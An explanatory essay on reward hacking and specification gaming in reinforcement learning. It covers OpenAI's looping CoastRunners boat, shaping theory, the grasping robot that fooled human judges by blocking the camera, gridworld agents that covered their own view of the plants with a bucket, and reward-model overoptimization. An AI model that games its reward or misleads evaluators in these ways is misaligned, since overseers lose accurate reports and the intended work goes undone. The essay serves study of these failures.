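# OpenAI's CoastRunners boat, hide-and-seek agents and Safety Gym as evidence about AI safety

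## What are the three demonstrations, and which terms do they need?

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, a rule scores the result, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Between 2016 and 2019 OpenAI, the American AI laboratory, published three pieces of work on such programs that people now cite in discussions of AI safety. The blog post *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (OpenAI, 21 December 2016) described a boat in the video game CoastRunners that circled for points instead of finishing the race. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, September 2019) reported on simulated hide-and-seek players that learned to build shelters and to break into them, partly by methods the researchers had not foreseen. On 21 November 2019 OpenAI released *Safety Gym*, a set of simulated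 tasks for measuring whether a program keeps to safety limits while it is still learning.

The three demonstrations are different kinds of work. The boat is an anecdote in a blog post, followed by some ideas for avoiding a repeat. The hide-and-seek paper is about capabilities. Its abstract does not mention safety, and unwanted behaviour gets one paragraph near the end, where Baker and colleagues list some flaws in the simulated world that the players had exploited. Safety Gym is a benchmark with 18 standard tasks, a scoring procedure and results for several existing training methods, and it is the only one of the three designed to measure anything about safety.

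### How an agent learns from reward

In RL, the agent is the program that chooses actions, and the environment is whatever it acts on. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes a loop in which the agent acts, the environment returns an observation, and the agent uses that observation to choose its next action.

A simulated warehouse cart starts on square 3 of an aisle five squares long, with a dead end at square 1 and a loading dock at square 5. At each step it receives an observation, which here is the number of its square (a cart with only a forward camera would have a more partial view). It takes an action, left or right, and then receives a reward, a number that comes from a rule the designer has written, the reward function. Here the rule gives −1 for every move and +10 for reaching the dock, which ends the run. Researchers call one run an episode, and the sum of its rewards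 the return. Driving straight to the dock takes two moves, for a return of 8. A cart that goes back and forth and takes six moves gets a return of 4.

The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, often by assigning a probability to each action. Before training, the cart might go left or right with equal probability on every square. It still reaches the dock eventually, but it takes 14 moves on average (a push against the dead end uses up a move), so its average return is −4. Nobody programs the route. Training runs many episodes and adjusts the policy after them, making actions that led to high returns more likely and actions that led to low returns less likely. Once the probability of going right has risen to 0.9 on every square, the cart takes about 2.5 moves on average, and its average return is about 7.5.

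OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening of an introduction to the field for learners, gives the general form. Write τ for an episode and r₀, r₁ and so on for its rewards. The return is

R(τ) = r₀ + r₁ + … + r_T

and the aim is to find the policy π with the highest expected return, J(π) = E[R(τ)], where the average runs over all the episodes that the policy might produce. A common variant multiplies each reward by a factor that shrinks with time, so that early rewards count for more. In deep RL, the modern form, the policy is a neural network and training adjusts its internal numbers, or parameters. The default hide-and-seek network had 1.6 million of them.

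That formula does not include the designer's purpose, which can affect training only through the reward function and environment the designer builds. If either departs from that purpose, the training procedure will not correct it.

### Why designers settle for proxies

The reward function for the cart in the aisle was easy to write because reaching the dock was the whole task. Most jobs are harder to write a reward for. The owner of a real warehouse wants orders to reach customers on time and unbroken, and no sensor in the building measures that. The designer can put a counter at the dock and reward the cart for each parcel that crosses the line. The count is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the designer wants.

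In the boat post, OpenAI wrote that designers end up with "imperfect but easily measured proxies" because it is often difficult or infeasible to capture exactly what they want from an agent. Amodei, Olah and colleagues gave a more specific reason in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a research agenda from June 2016. An agent can usually confirm the state of the world only through imperfect perception. For example, an office-cleaning robot can't directly check whether the office is clean, so its designer may have to base its reward on how much mess its camera shows. Baker and colleagues complained that writing reward functions or collecting human demonstrations for physical tasks can also be slow and costly. A video game already has a score, so it is easy to see why researchers use it.

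A proxy often tracks the goal well enough under ordinary conditions, but it can stop tracking it once something optimizes hard for the proxy itself. Economists call this Goodhart's law, and Amodei and colleagues illustrated it with a cleaning robot. A robot that uses more bleach has normally done more cleaning, but if its reward depends on bleach used, it can earn as much reward by pouring bleach down the drain.

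*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a post from the AI laboratory DeepMind, explains why the demands on the reward designer grow as agents get better. A weak training algorithm may never find the drain, in which case the flawed reward does no visible harm, but a stronger algorithm may find it. The same reward function can therefore work well for years and fail after the algorithm improves.

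### Telling the failures apart

Writers on AI safety use several terms for what goes wrong, and they do not all define them the same way. The warehouse cart can illustrate each term.

Suppose the cart learns to carry one parcel back and forth across the dock line, collecting a reward at every crossing. The counter works as designed, but the designer chose the wrong thing to count. This is specification gaming, which Krakovna and colleagues defined as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. Amodei and colleagues called it reward hacking, as do many later papers.

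Now suppose that the cart's software can write to the memory where the counter keeps its total, and the cart learns to put a large number there. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) called this reward tampering in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, meaning that the agent interferes with the process that produces the reward. They distinguished between altering the reward function and corrupting the information that reaches it. Overwriting the total is an example of the first kind, and waving a loose label in front of the sensor would be an example of the second. They thought that RL agents of the time were mostly incapable of serious tampering.

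The two problems need different fixes, because a better choice of what to count will stop the shuttling but won't prevent a cart from editing the total. Researchers still use the terms loosely. Amodei and colleagues classed tampering as reward hacking, and Krakovna and colleagues treated it as one of the challenges in solving specification gaming, whereas Everitt and colleagues excluded the gaming of a badly designed reward function from their definition of tampering. Two papers that both report "reward hacking" may well be describing different things.

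An environment exploit is the use of a flaw or unplanned feature in the simulated world. For example, if the simulator handles collisions badly at high speed, the cart might learn to drive straight through the corner of a shelf. The reward function may be correct here, since the parcel does arrive in the simulation, and the problem shows up when somebody builds the cart. Krakovna and colleagues would still count this as specification gaming, because they take the task specification to include the training environment as well as the reward. They also rejected the idea that such cases are irrelevant outside simulators, because the underlying fault is a designer's false assumption, and a designer can just as easily assume, wrongly, that real traffic infrastructure has no software bugs. That seems right, but a separate name is still useful because it leaves open whether the reward was at fault.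 This matters for hide-and-seek because the seekers' trick of riding on top of boxes depended on how the simulator handled movement, while the reward measured exactly what the game is about, which is whether anyone had been seen.

An emergent strategy is behaviour that nobody programmed or directly rewarded, but that arises because it helps with the objective. If two carts in the warehouse are each rewarded for their own deliveries, one may learn to park across the aisle and block the other, even though nothing in the reward function refers to blocking. The second cart may then learn to push the first aside, which gives the first a new problem to solve. An autocurriculum is a sequence like this, in which competing learners set one another harder and harder problems as each adapts. It was the main subject of the hide-and-seek paper, where Baker and colleagues stressed that the agents had no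 direct incentive to touch the objects around them.

Emergent or surprising behavior can be good. If the cart learns to collect its parcels in an order no human would have picked, and finishes early with nothing broken, the result is both surprising and good. Krakovna and colleagues gave a real example, Move 37, which DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol. The pivotal move astonished human experts. They placed such solutions on a spectrum with undesirable ones and conceded that they had no objective way to tell them apart. The distinction depends on what the designer wanted, and sometimes the designer wanted two things. A researcher testing a learning algorithm on a game may be pleased when it finds a loophole, since that shows how well the algorithm searches, but the same loophole is a defect to anyone who needs the task done.

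Safe exploration is a different sort of problem because it can arise even when the objective is right. An agent that learns by trial and error will try some harmful actions. A real cart that is still learning how fast it can take a corner may hit a worker, even if its reward function is faultless and its final policy would never hit anyone. In a simulator, the collision harms no one. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the paper behind Safety Gym, Ray, Achiam and Amodei expected the problem to become pressing as training moved into the real world, because simulators would struggle to capture things like interactions between machines and people.

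OpenAI's preferred framework was constrained RL, which keeps the reward for the task and adds a separate measure of harm, called the cost, with a limit that the designer chooses. For the cart, the reward might be for deliveries and the cost might count collisions, with a limit of one collision per thousand trips. One way to train under such a limit is a Lagrangian method, which penalizes collisions and raises the penalty while the cart exceeds the limit and lowers it while the cart is within it. In ordinary RL, the designer has to fix the penalty in advance, and OpenAI pointed out that if it is too low relative to the reward per trip, reckless driving may be the policy with the best return.

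### *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*

Two of these ideas, reward hacking and safe exploration, were on the research agenda before any of the three demonstrations appeared. Amodei and colleagues, six researchers from Google Brain, Stanford, Berkeley and OpenAI, published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in June 2016. They thought the public debate's focus on extreme scenarios with superintelligent machines could lead to needlessly speculative discussion. They wrote instead about accidents, which they defined as harmful and unexpected results from a system whose designer intended something else, and looked for problems that researchers could start experimenting on at once. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) still called their taxonomy commonly cited, and tested three of its definitions against real-world cases.

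The agenda sorted five problems by where the design goes wrong and illustrated them with a fictional office-cleaning robot. If the designer writes down the wrong objective, the robot may knock over a vase because that is the quicker way to clean (a negative side effect), or switch off its vision so that it doesn't find any mess (reward hacking). If the designer knows the right objective but can't check it often enough, the problem is scalable oversight. Even if the objective is right, the learning may go badly, as when the robot experiments with a wet mop in an electrical outlet (safe exploration) or takes habits from the office that are dangerous on a factory floor (distributional shift).

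Amodei and colleagues argued that cases of reward hacking have general causes, and are not just individual designers' mistakes that more care would prevent. These causes include imperfect perception, Goodhart's law, and the complexity of the systems, which makes an exploitable bug more likely. In one real case they cited, an evolutionary algorithm meant to produce a timekeeping circuit instead produced a radio that picked up signals from a nearby PC, and RL agents were already exploiting glitches to win video games. The researchers thought the topic lacked experiments, since most of the work so far had been theoretical.

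Safe exploration was arguably the most studied of the five problems. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggested a broad suite of toy environments with different kinds of pitfall, on which researchers could compare methods. Three years later, Ray and colleagues found that the field still had no standard set of environments for comparing methods, and released Safety Gym as one.

Dario Amodei and Jack Clark published the CoastRunners post six months after "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", the agenda on which Amodei was first author, and referred readers to it for a longer treatment. The boat therefore illustrated a problem Amodei had already described, and it was not the first known case of an agent exploiting a game. It is still a useful example because the mistake was honest. OpenAI had included CoastRunners in an internal benchmark for racing games, assuming that the score would reflect progress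 in the race.

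## What did the CoastRunners boat do, and why did looping pay?

CoastRunners is a boat-racing browser game. Most players try to finish the course quickly and, ideally, ahead of the other boats. They earn points by hitting targets along the route, and OpenAI noted that the game does not directly reward progress around the course. Players who race normally hit targets as they go, so it was natural to treat the score as a guide to how the race was going.

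The trained agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and keep knocking over three targets, timing its movement to reach each one just as it reappeared. The boat repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track, but it scored 20 percent more on average than human players.

OpenAI also claimed that the agent's looping scored higher than anyone could by completing the course in the normal way. This matters more than the 20 percent figure. If it is true, the fault lies in the reward, and a better learning algorithm would only have settled in the lagoon sooner. Otherwise, the agent may have circled simply because it never learned to do anything better, a problem that a better algorithm would have fixed. Finishing a race takes a long stretch of correct steering, whereas a boat can hit a nearby target by accident, and trial and error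 tends to reinforce whatever the agent comes across early.

The comparison with human players doesn't show which of these explanations is right. The players were presumably trying to win the race, and someone told to collect as many points as possible might have found the lagoon too. The best evidence would be the score of an expert who finishes the course and hits every target on the way. OpenAI's stronger claim implies that somebody had at least estimated that score, but the post doesn't include it.

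### What OpenAI did not publish

The post is short and omits most of what a researcher would want to know about the experiment. OpenAI did not name the learning algorithm or give the number of training runs, the training time, the points per target or the length of each game. It also did not report how often training led the boat to loop in the lagoon, how many people were in the human comparison, or what instructions they had. It released no code with the post.

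Some of these gaps change what the result means. "On average 20 percent higher" could be an average over many games by one trained agent, or over several agents that OpenAI trained separately. If OpenAI trained twenty agents and all of them ended up in the lagoon, the scoring system leads almost any learner there. If only one did, the loophole still exists, but a designer who tests a reward function by training one agent would probably miss it.

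No independent account supplies the missing details. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, lists the boat as *Incident 65* and cites only one report, OpenAI's own post. It classes the problem as one of specification and lists the system's level of autonomy as unclear or unknown.

OpenAI later reported similar behaviour in other games. In its announcement of *Gym Retro*, a collection of games for training agents, it described "numerous examples" of agents that farmed for reward, defined as the increase in game score, and did not complete the game's implicit mission. Characters in two games, Cheese Cat-Astrophe and Blades of Vengeance, got stuck in infinite loops because looping earned points quickly. This makes it unlikely that the boat's looping was a fluke of one badly designed game. The examples don't show how common the behaviour is, since OpenAI didn't say how many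 games it had tried without seeing any farming.

### What became of Universe

The boat was an early product of Universe, OpenAI's platform for training agents on existing software. Clark (2016) announced Universe's launch in his newsletter, *Import AI*, on 5 December, about two weeks before OpenAI's post about the boat. He hoped Universe would advance RL as large datasets had advanced other parts of AI.

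According to the *Universe* documentation, OpenAI packed each program into a container, which bundles software with everything it needs to run, and connected the agent to it through a remote desktop. The agent received the pixels on the screen and sent back key presses and mouse movements, while a separate channel carried the reward. The first release had more than 1,000 environments, a few hundred of them with reward signals. The browser games ran in a copy of Chrome with Flash, the plug-in that many web games then needed. Everything ran in real time, so a game carried on even if the agent sent no action.

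An agent connected this way has the same controls as a person at a keyboard. The boat's high score therefore came from ordinary play, with no sign of reward tampering.

OpenAI deprecated Universe in favour of Gym Retro, which OpenAI's *Retro Contest* (2018) introduced on 5 April 2018 with 30 Sega Genesis games. Gym Retro grew to about 1,000 games, but it runs them on emulators of old consoles such as the Game Boy and the Atari 2600. It doesn't list browser games among its systems, so a researcher can't simply move the boat experiment to it. OpenAI archived Gym Retro on 29 May 2026. According to the Farama Foundation, Gym, the programming interface underneath Universe, was wholly unmaintained by late 2020. The foundation's team took Gym over in early 2021 and later changed its core.

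Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the original experiment exactly, because OpenAI never published the algorithm or settings, but something close may be possible. In 2016 OpenAI let anyone download the containers. Each browser-game container included its own browser, so if CoastRunners was among the games released, a surviving copy might still start on a machine with old enough versions of Python and Gym. A researcher would then have to pick an algorithm. If the new agent also went to the lagoon, that would be good evidence that the game's scoring encourages looping. If it didn't, the result would reveal little about the 2016 agent, since a different algorithm might never find the lagoon.

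### An example with invented numbers

OpenAI gave no point values, so every number in this example is invented. Suppose the targets on the course are worth 400 points in total. A boat that races properly collects them all and finishes in 100 seconds, after which it can earn nothing more. The three targets in the lagoon are worth 10 points each. A boat circling there hits one every 2 seconds, so each circle takes 6 seconds and earns 30 points.

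If the game lasts 100 seconds, racing earns 400 points and looping earns 500. If it lasts 200 seconds, looping earns 1,000, but racing still earns 400 because the boat has already finished the course. Looping would win a long enough game even if each circle earned fewer points. At 15 points a circle, it would earn only 250 points in 100 seconds, but it would overtake racing after 160 seconds.

The obvious repair is a bonus for finishing, but to choose its size the designer needs to know how long the game lasts and how many points the lagoon yields. To make racing better than looping, the bonus has to exceed 100 points in the short game and 600 in the long one. In general, for a game of T seconds (with T at least 100), it has to exceed 5T − 400. A designer who hasn't already found the loophole won't know how many points the lagoon yields, and will have to guess the size of the bonus.

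Even with a big enough bonus, the boat doesn't have to choose between racing and looping in the long game, since it can loop for 100 seconds and then race. The table shows what each plan earns in 200 seconds, assuming the boat loses no time getting to or from the lagoon.

| Plan | No bonus | Finishing bonus of 700 |
|---|---|---|
| Race at once | 400 | 1,100 |
| Loop throughout | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Loop for 100 seconds, then race | 900 | 1,600 |

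With the bonus, the boat finishes, but as late as it can. A larger bonus won't change this, because it adds the same amount to both plans that end at the finish line. The designer wanted a fast finish, so the reward also has to penalize delay. A penalty of 6 points for every second before the finish would outweigh the 5 points the boat earns each second in the lagoon. With this penalty and the 700-point bonus, racing at once earns 500 points, looping first earns 400, and looping throughout loses 200.

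Many RL algorithms also discount later rewards by a factor γ (gamma), often 0.99, for every step of delay. Universe's default target was 60 frames a second, so a finish line 100 seconds away would be 6,000 frames away. If the agent acted on every frame with γ = 0.99, then seen from the start, a finishing bonus would keep less than a trillionth of a trillionth of its value, while a target two seconds away would keep about 30 percent. No bonus of a sensible size would make that boat race. But with 10 actions a second and γ = 0.999, the finishing bonus would keep about 37 percent. OpenAI didn't report the discount or how often the agent acted, so nobody can tell whether a bonus would have been enough in its experiment.

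### The bicycle that rode in circles

Researchers had seen an agent circle for reward almost two decades before the boat. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a simulated cyclist to balance and then ride to a goal. This is hard to learn if the only reward comes at the end, because a beginner falls off long before reaching the goal, so they gave extra reward along the way, a technique known as reward shaping. The course notes *Reward Shaping* trace the idea to the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who in 1938 proposed guiding animals towards complex behaviour through simple steps.

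In their first experiments, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode the bicycle in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres near the starting point. On each lap it earned reward while approaching the goal and lost none while riding away.

Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrate the problem with a bicycle on a road that has four positions and a goal at the far end. The bicycle loses 1 point for each move along the road and gains 100 for the last move, into the goal. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 points for each forward move between positions. Such a move now gains 2 points and a move back loses 1, so the bicycle gains 1 point each time it rides forward and back. It can repeat this forever and still collect the 100 later, so it can always gain more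 by delaying the finish.

The fix is to subtract the 3 points when the bicycle moves back. Klassen gave the four positions the values 0, 3, 6 and 9 and added the change in value to the reward for each move. The bicycle then loses 2 points by riding forward and back, just as it did before the designer added anything.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this repair into a theorem. The designer first chooses a potential Φ (phi), a function that gives each state of the environment a number, for example a higher one nearer the goal. For a move from state s to state s′, the added reward is

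F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

When γ = 1 there is no discounting, and the added rewards along a path from s₀ through s₁ and s₂ to sₙ are

(Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + (Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … + (Φ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)) = Φ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

The intermediate terms cancel. If the path is a closed loop, such as a bicycle riding in a circle, sₙ is the same state as s₀, so the extra rewards total zero for any potential and any loop length.

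When γ is below 1, the discounted sum of the added rewards over n steps is γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). If the potential is bounded, the first term approaches zero as n grows, leaving −Φ(s₀), which depends on where the agent starts but not on what it does. The added rewards therefore shift every policy's return by the same amount, so the best policy remains the best. Klassen pointed out that the same reasoning applies to nearly optimal policies.

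When γ = 1, the theorem requires every run to eventually reach a final state that the agent can't leave and where it earns nothing more. This state has the same potential, normally zero, however the run ended.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other change to the reward, apart from rescaling it, risks making a worse policy optimal unless the designer knows more about the environment. They traced some well-known bugs in reward shaping to extra rewards that did not come from a potential. The general result may be older than their paper, since *Reward Shaping* credits a similar one to Porteus in 1975. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extended it by describing all the changes to a reward that preserve the optimal policies.

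### Why a potential would not have repaired the boat

The boat looks like another case of the same mistake. In their survey of specification gaming, Krakovna and colleagues treated the points for hitting targets as a shaping reward that changed the optimal policy because it was not potential-based.

The points could not have come from a potential based on the boat's position and the state of the targets. After one lap of the lagoon, the boat is back where it started and the targets are standing again, but the boat has more points. A potential would have given that lap a total of zero points.

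But designers add shaping to a reward that already expresses the task. In the bicycle's case, that was the reward for reaching its goal. OpenAI added nothing to the boat game's score and mentioned no points for finishing, so as far as anyone can tell from the post, the reward didn't include the aim of the race. Shaping that follows the theorem preserves whatever the original reward favours, so it can't add an aim that the original reward leaves out.

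Suppose the designer of the invented race keeps the game's score as the original reward and adds a potential for progress, which rises from 0 at the start to 400 at the finish line and returns to 0 when the run is over. In the 200-second game, a boat that races gains 400 points of potential and loses them at the end, so its return is still 400. A boat that loops gains potential on one side of the lagoon and loses it on the other, so its return is still 1,000. The theorem guarantees that looping, which was the better policy before the repair, remains better afterwards.

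The designer could instead follow Krakovna and colleagues, treat the target points as the shaping reward, and replace them with the potential. Circling in the lagoon would then earn nothing, but neither would racing, because removing the target points leaves no original reward for finishing. Every policy would have a return of zero, including one that leaves the boat at the starting line.

A programmer might forget the last step and let the boat keep its potential when the run ends. A boat that finished would keep 400 points, and one still in the lagoon might keep 150. This could work quite well, since the boat would have a reason to finish and no reason to circle. The designer would be rewarding the boat for where it ends up, which amounts to a finishing bonus. The theorem would no longer apply, because the addition would change which policy is best, as the designer needed it to.

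The subtraction at the end also explains why an agent could farm the reward in Gym Retro. That reward was the increase in the game score from one moment to the next, which looks like a difference in potential with the score as Φ. But the theorem would also require subtracting the whole score at the end of the run. The game doesn't do this, so an agent keeps the points it farms.

Potentials are still useful once the reward includes the real aim. In one of the experiments by Ng and colleagues that Klassen described, an agent had to pick up numbered flags on a grid in order and then go to a goal. The potential rose with each flag, and because the state recorded which flags the agent already had, going back to an old one added nothing. A boat race could use numbered gates in the same way. But on the grid, the agent lost a point for each step and the run ended at the goal, so a quick finish was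 already the best policy without the potential, which only helped the agent find that policy.

If CoastRunners awarded some points for finishing, which OpenAI's description doesn't quite rule out, the explanation by Krakovna and colleagues fits better. Replacing the target points with a potential would then have made finishing better than circling, even if the award for finishing was small. Without such an award, the goal of finishing had to come from outside the game, and the human demonstrations and feedback that OpenAI suggested in the post were ways to supply it.

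## What did research after the boat measure?

OpenAI ended its post about the boat with three possible remedies. An agent could learn by imitating human demonstrations, since the vast majority of people would try to finish the race. It could learn from human feedback, with a person judging how well each game went or sharing control of the boat. Or it could train on many similar games and infer what racing games usually reward, instead of relying on the quirks of one game's score.

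According to the post, such methods could still fail. An agent that has played many racing games with a small penalty for leaving the road might treat leaving the road as a minor matter in a setting where it is dangerous. A neural network that supplies the reward may also give high rewards to strange situations that match no reasonable goal. Much of the later research measured what happens when an agent trains against a network with this kind of flaw.

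A more basic limit of imitation is that somebody has to be able to do the task. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) pointed out that people can't easily demonstrate movements for a robot with many joints and a body unlike their own, and pursued human feedback instead. Dario Amodei, who had co-written the boat post six months earlier, was a co-author, but the paper doesn't cite the boat.

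### Learning a reward from comparisons

In their method the agent's reward comes from a second neural network, the reward model, and the agent never receives the game's score. Three processes run at the same time. The agent acts and trains on the reward the model predicts. The software picks pairs of clips of the agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and a person chooses the better clip, calls them equal or declines to compare them. The reward model trains to predict the person's choices.

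To turn rewards into predicted choices, add up the predicted reward over each clip and call the totals S₁ and S₂. The predicted probability that the person prefers the first clip is

P = e^S₁ / (e^S₁ + e^S₂)

If the totals are 3 and 1, the predicted chance that the person picks the first clip is about 88 percent. If the person picks the second clip, training adjusts the model to narrow or reverse the gap. Similarly, the difference between two chess players' ratings gives an estimate of who will win.

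On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents that Christiano and colleagues trained with 700 comparisons nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. On seven Atari games, the researchers used 5,500 comparisons and got more mixed results. The experiments with real people took between 30 minutes and five hours of their time, and the feedback covered less than 1 percent of the agents' interactions. With 900 comparisons and less than an hour of work, the researchers also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a task that had no reward function.

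These results make it plausible that a little feedback would have got the boat out of its lagoon, as OpenAI had guessed. In the driving game Enduro, human feedback beat one standard algorithm trained on the game's own score, because people gave the agent credit for any progress towards passing other cars. But the agent failed to beat the first level of Q*bert with real human feedback, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. Short clips might also have been a problem in CoastRunners. A two-second clip of a boat hitting a target looks like good racing, and may be too short to show that the boat is going in circles.

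The timing of the feedback also matters. In one test, Christiano and colleagues gathered all the comparisons at the start of training, so the reward model learned only from early play and captured only part of the true reward. In Pong, a simple version of table tennis, this sometimes produced agents that avoided losing points but didn't score any, and that repeated the same volley endlessly, much as the boat repeated its loop. The comparisons came from the game's true score, so human error can't explain the result. The reward model had no data on the kind of play the agent later discovered.

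### The gripper that only appeared to grasp

New comparisons don't help if the person making them can't see what is happening. OpenAI's 2017 blog post about the same research, *Learning from human preferences*, describes a robot trained to grasp items. It learned to put its gripper between the camera and the object, which fooled the human judges into thinking it was grasping the object. OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene as visual cues.

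The boat's score counted the wrong thing. The gripper's reward model, by contrast, could predict the judges' choices perfectly and still be wrong, because the judges had misread the camera image. More comparisons from the same angle would have reinforced the mistake. The white lines helped by giving the judges better information, but a designer has to notice the trick before adding them.

### The boat race as a gridworld

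DeepMind's *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) introduced a set of small test environments on grids of at most ten squares by ten. One of them, explicitly based on CoastRunners, turned the boat's behavior into a repeatable test. In each environment, the agent receives a reward, while a performance score hidden from it measures what the designers want. When the two differ, researchers can see how far the agent has gone wrong.

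The boat race track is a ring of eight squares around a central block, and every second square has an arrow pointing clockwise. The boat earns 3 points whenever it enters an arrow square in the direction of the arrow, and loses 1 point for every move. A game lasts 100 moves. The hidden score is clockwise travel minus anticlockwise travel.

The boat can exploit a loophole by entering an arrow square, backing out and entering it again. This earns 3 points for every two moves, the same as sailing round the track, where every second square has an arrow. Either way, the boat collects 150 points for arrows, loses 100 for moves and ends with 50, even though it completes twelve and a half laps by sailing round the track and none by going back and forth.

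According to OpenAI, looping in CoastRunners earned more reward than racing, whereas here the unintended behaviour earns exactly as much as the intended one. The intended behaviour is therefore among the best policies available to the agent, but the reward does not favour it over the unintended one.

Leike and colleagues trained two standard deep RL algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million moves each from 20 random seeds and dropped the worst-performing quarter of the runs. Both learned to collect a high reward by going back and forth on the track instead of completing the race. This is probably because going back and forth is easier to learn, since the agent needs the right move on only two squares instead of eight.

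Both algorithms also failed a test in which an agent earns reward for every tomato plant that looks watered. If the agent steps onto a certain square, a bucket covers its head and makes every plant appear watered. The agents learned to use the bucket instead of watering the plants.

Unlike the original boat post, these experiments have named algorithms, repeated runs and public code. They show that ordinary algorithms will use such loopholes, but they can't show how often designers leave one by accident, because Leike and colleagues put the loopholes there deliberately.

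"AI Safety Gridworlds" also anticipates the complaint that its tests are unfair because the agent cannot see the hidden score. It replies that real reward functions are often wrong too, and that the aim is to build agents that follow an objective in spirit, so tuning an agent to the hidden score would not solve the problem. The paper suggests that a learned reward might be a solution, but warns that agents could still game one that was slightly wrong where feedback was scarce.

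### Do more capable agents do more damage?

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) varied the size of the agents, which the gridworld experiments had kept fixed. They cited the gridworld race but not the original boat, and used four more realistic simulations, in which an agent controls cars on a highway, sets social-distancing rules during an epidemic, flies a plane in the Atari game Riverraid, or gives insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes. They wrote nine flawed proxy rewards, trained agents on each, and scored the agents on the true reward.

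As the number of parameters in the networks grew by two to four orders of magnitude, the true reward fell for five of the nine proxies. In four of those cases it fell suddenly, as the agent switched to a different strategy. Pan and colleagues called these sudden changes phase transitions.

In one traffic simulation, the true aim was a short average commute, but the proxy was the cars' average speed. Smaller networks let their cars merge onto the highway, which slowed the traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp so that the other cars didn't have to slow down. In an invented example, one of ten cars is on the ramp. If it merges, all ten travel at 20 metres per second and cover a kilometre in 50 seconds. If it stops, the other nine travel at 25 metres per second, which raises the average speed to 22.5. Those nine cover the kilometre in 40 seconds, but if the tenth waits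 ten minutes before driving it at the same speed, the average journey time doubles to 100 seconds.

Pan and colleagues also checked whether the proxies were obviously bad from the start, and found that most were not. The proxy and true rewards usually had a strong positive correlation, even in some cases where larger agents ended up with a lower true reward. A designer who compared the two on ordinary runs would often have seen nothing wrong.

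The researchers then tried to detect bad agents automatically by comparing their actions with those of a smaller, trusted agent. Each detector scored below 60 percent on at least one task, where guessing would score 50 percent.

This is good evidence that a flawed reward can look harmless until a more capable agent optimizes it, as Krakovna and colleagues had argued. But the count of five depends partly on how Pan and colleagues defined the true reward. In the diabetes simulation, larger networks lowered the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin, and the true reward was based on the patient's expected cost. Someone who cared more about health than money would say the larger networks did better. In the epidemic simulation, the larger agent kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low by acting early, but it scored worse because the true reward also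 penalized the political backlash from imposing rules before people could see the danger. The traffic results are more convincing because hardly anyone wants a car to wait on a ramp forever.

Training time mattered as well as network size. One proxy reward for Riverraid gave too little weight to smooth flying. Larger networks did no harm with this proxy, but when Pan and colleagues trained an agent on it for longer, the true reward rose at first and then fell.

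### The curve of true against proxy reward

By 2022, researchers were training language models with the method of Christiano and colleagues, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns from their choices, and the language model trains on the predicted reward. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how far such training can go before the answers get worse. They did not cite the boat, but they mentioned the gripper in a footnote.

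Measuring this with human judges would have cost too much, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in their place, which they called the gold model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these to train smaller proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model's answers against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

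They optimized in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. The other method was ordinary RL. In both cases they measured how far the output had moved from the original model's output, using a standard quantity called the KL divergence, and wrote d for its square root. The gold score followed these curves:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

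RL: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constant α sets how fast the score improves at first, and β sets how quickly the proxy's flaws reduce that improvement. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The RL curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance.

For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so it is easy to work out an example. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the formula gives:

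| Number of answers (n) | KL divergence | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

In this example, using the proxy to choose from 60,000 answers gives a worse result than using it to choose from ten. Gao and colleagues settled on the best-of-n formula after seeing data only up to n = 1,000, then found that it still made accurate predictions up to n = 60,000. This is much stronger evidence for the formula than a fit to data they already had.

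Gao and colleagues thought the true score falls mainly because optimization pushes answers outside the range of the proxy's training data. For example, longer answers may always have been better in that data, so the proxy keeps rewarding length after it has stopped helping. This is close to the weakness that OpenAI had conceded in the boat post. Random noise alone would probably not make the true score fall. If the proxy were just the true reward plus noise, choosing answers with high proxy scores would partly mean choosing answers with lucky noise, so the true score would rise more slowly than the proxy score. Under fairly standard assumptions about the noise, it would never fall.

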